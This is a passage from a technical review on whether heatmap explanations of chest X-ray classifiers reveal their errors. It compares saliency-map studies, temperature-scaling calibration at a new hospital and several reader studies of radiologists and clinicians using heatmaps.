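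The paper doesn't compare these maps with those of healthy patients. It counts a miss as confident if the network gave a patient with pneumothorax a probability of at most 0.1. A Grad-CAM map shows only positive evidence, and the network found very little in these cases. The printed map is usually rescaled to its own maximum, so faint traces at the border can look bright. Maps of healthy patients with equally low probabilities may look the same. If so, almost any confident "no" would come with a map that highlights the edges, and most of those answers would be correct because only about 6% of the patients had a pneumothorax. This would also explain why the larger study found concentrated maps in missed findings, since it included near misses.

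| | Chapagai and colleagues | Poudel and Veksler | *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 6,790 positive calls by DenseNet-121 | About 14 in total, by three networks | 8 confident false alarms, and confident misses without a count |
| Selection of cases | All positive calls; missed findings separately | All errors together | Only very high or very low probabilities |
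| Judgement of the maps | Region score | By eye | By eye |
| Correction for the region's area | Yes | No | No |
| Comparison with confidence | Yes | No | No |
| Images from a new hospital | Yes | No | Yes |

The lack of a correction for lung area matters because much of a chest image isn't lung, so even a random map would often fall mostly outside the lungs. The lack of a comparison with the classifier's confidence matters more, because misclassified images are often borderline cases that the predicted probability alone might have identified. The lung cancer results justify repeating the analysis on more misclassified images, but they are too few to outweigh the larger study.

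### How far the network's confidence can be trusted

Confidence has its own problems at a new hospital. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, the DenseNet's AUROC for pneumothorax fell from 0.935 on CheXpert to 0.810 on MIMIC-CXR, and its average confidence in its wrong predictions there was 79%. The team tried to correct the probabilities with temperature scaling, which divides the network's score *z* by a constant *T* before converting it to a probability:

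*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z* / *T*))

They chose *T* on 202 CheXpert images and applied it unchanged to MIMIC-CXR. All four values of *T*, for two networks and two diseases, were below 1. The average confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four cases, to 82% for the DenseNet's pneumothorax predictions. This consistency follows from the formula, because any *T* below 1 pushes every probability away from 0.5, but the team presents it as a warning about calibration. At *T* = 0.82, an output of 0.80 becomes 0.84 whether the prediction is right or wrong. The correction also did not make the probabilities consistently more accurate at the new hospital, which is more informative than the rise in confidence.

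Temperature scaling doesn't change how cases rank by confidence, and error detection depends on that ranking. A hospital can therefore review the least confident predictions first, even if predictions made with 90% confidence aren't correct nine times out of ten.

### Maps that cover a lesion the network missed

Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, used the radiologists' boxes in VinDr-CXR to sort missed findings into "attentive" misses, where the map covered the lesion, and "blind" misses, where it did not. They examined 1,528 integrated gradients maps from three networks. Of the misses by one network, a transformer called Swin-B, 51.4% were attentive, including every missed enlarged heart.

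The distinction between attentive and blind misses could help developers decide what to repair. An attentive miss might need a different threshold or more training on similar-looking diseases, whereas in a blind miss the network may not have detected the lesion at all. But the maps explained the class the network ranked highest, so in an attentive miss the lesion may have served as evidence for a different disease. A map can also easily cover a large box, such as one around the heart. And since the sorting requires a radiologist's box, it can't be used to warn anyone about a new patient.

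The audit's false positives support the larger study, because when a network predicted the wrong disease, its map concentrated on real abnormalities more than chance would predict. Even for correct predictions, at most 15% of the map was inside the boxes. The results are less reliable for DenseNet-121, which narrowly failed the test of replacing its weights with random ones. Zain and colleagues conclude that overlap between a map and a lesion should not count as evidence of a correct diagnosis.

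This does not contradict *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), which reported that Grad-CAM located findings better when the network was more confident. That comparison covers only patients who have the disease, whereas a doctor reviewing a positive prediction doesn't yet know whether the patient has it.

### Whether heatmaps help readers catch errors

A doctor might notice something in a map that a region score does not measure, such as a bright spot on a harmless rib. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that heatmaps help. In the study, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 CheXpert images. All saw the network's score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap.

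| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Share of lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Followed the network when it was right | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the network when it was wrong | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on images with and without a lesion. The gain came from radiologists with heatmaps following the network's correct predictions more often. They caught fewer of its errors, but this difference is uncertain because the network's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 50 images.

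These figures suggest that the benefit depends on how often the network is wrong. If *e* is that share and the radiologists' behaviour stays the same, heatmaps change their overall accuracy, in percentage points, by

(1 − *e*) × 9.7 − *e* × 6.9.

At *e* = 10%, the value in the experiment, the change is +8.0 points. It falls to zero at *e* = 58%, which is within the range of 47% to 64% for DenseNet-121's positive calls at the three sites. This is only a rough guide, because radiologists would probably rely less on a network that made so many mistakes.

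In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues studied how good and bad maps affected 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't radiologists. Each participant judged 80 images with advice from a network that was right 70% of the time. Some of the advice came with a Grad-CAM map, a written explanation or both. Three radiologists had rated how medically correct each explanation was.

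Averaged over all cases, no type of explanation made a significant difference. But when the advice was wrong and the map looked good, or the advice was right and the map looked bad, maps lowered the participants' accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was 6.2 points lower with a written explanation alone than with a map. Text and a map together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over advice without an explanation when their quality matched the correctness of the advice.

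The team chose the images so that good and bad explanations were about equally common, so the study doesn't show how often a hospital would encounter misleading maps. The results of Chapagai and colleagues suggest that wrong predictions with a plausible map would be common. The radiologists in the study by Kayser and colleagues did tend to rate explanations lower when the advice was wrong, but they were judging whether the explanation was true, and a map can hardly mark the right place for a disease that isn't there.

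*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that diagnosed limb X-rays. The network had performed well on test images from its training source but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from a new hospital in Australia. The 94 radiographers and students saw a heatmap first and then the network's diagnosis. This feedback generally improved their accuracy, but not when the network was wrong, which is when a warning would have mattered. It also did not help students on X-rays that showed disease.

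Two smaller studies used other kinds of scan. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with a network's prediction and 88.5% with a saliency map as well. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM. They always read the scans without the map first, so familiarity with the images may have helped, and the study did not include a comparison with the network's answer alone.

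Readers may also disagree about what a map marks. *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* (2022) asked radiologists to describe the areas that a lung cancer network had relied on, and they agreed on the main label for only 12% of those areas.

Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the most direct test of whether clinicians notice a shortcut in a heatmap. The experiment used deliberately biased networks and asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with respiratory failure. Half of them saw heatmaps of the chest X-rays along with the network's predictions. The biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of 2.3 points could be due to chance, though its confidence interval, from −2.7 to 7.2, also allows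 for a useful benefit. Most of the harm remained even though, according to the University of Michigan's posting of the same article, the heatmaps openly marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.
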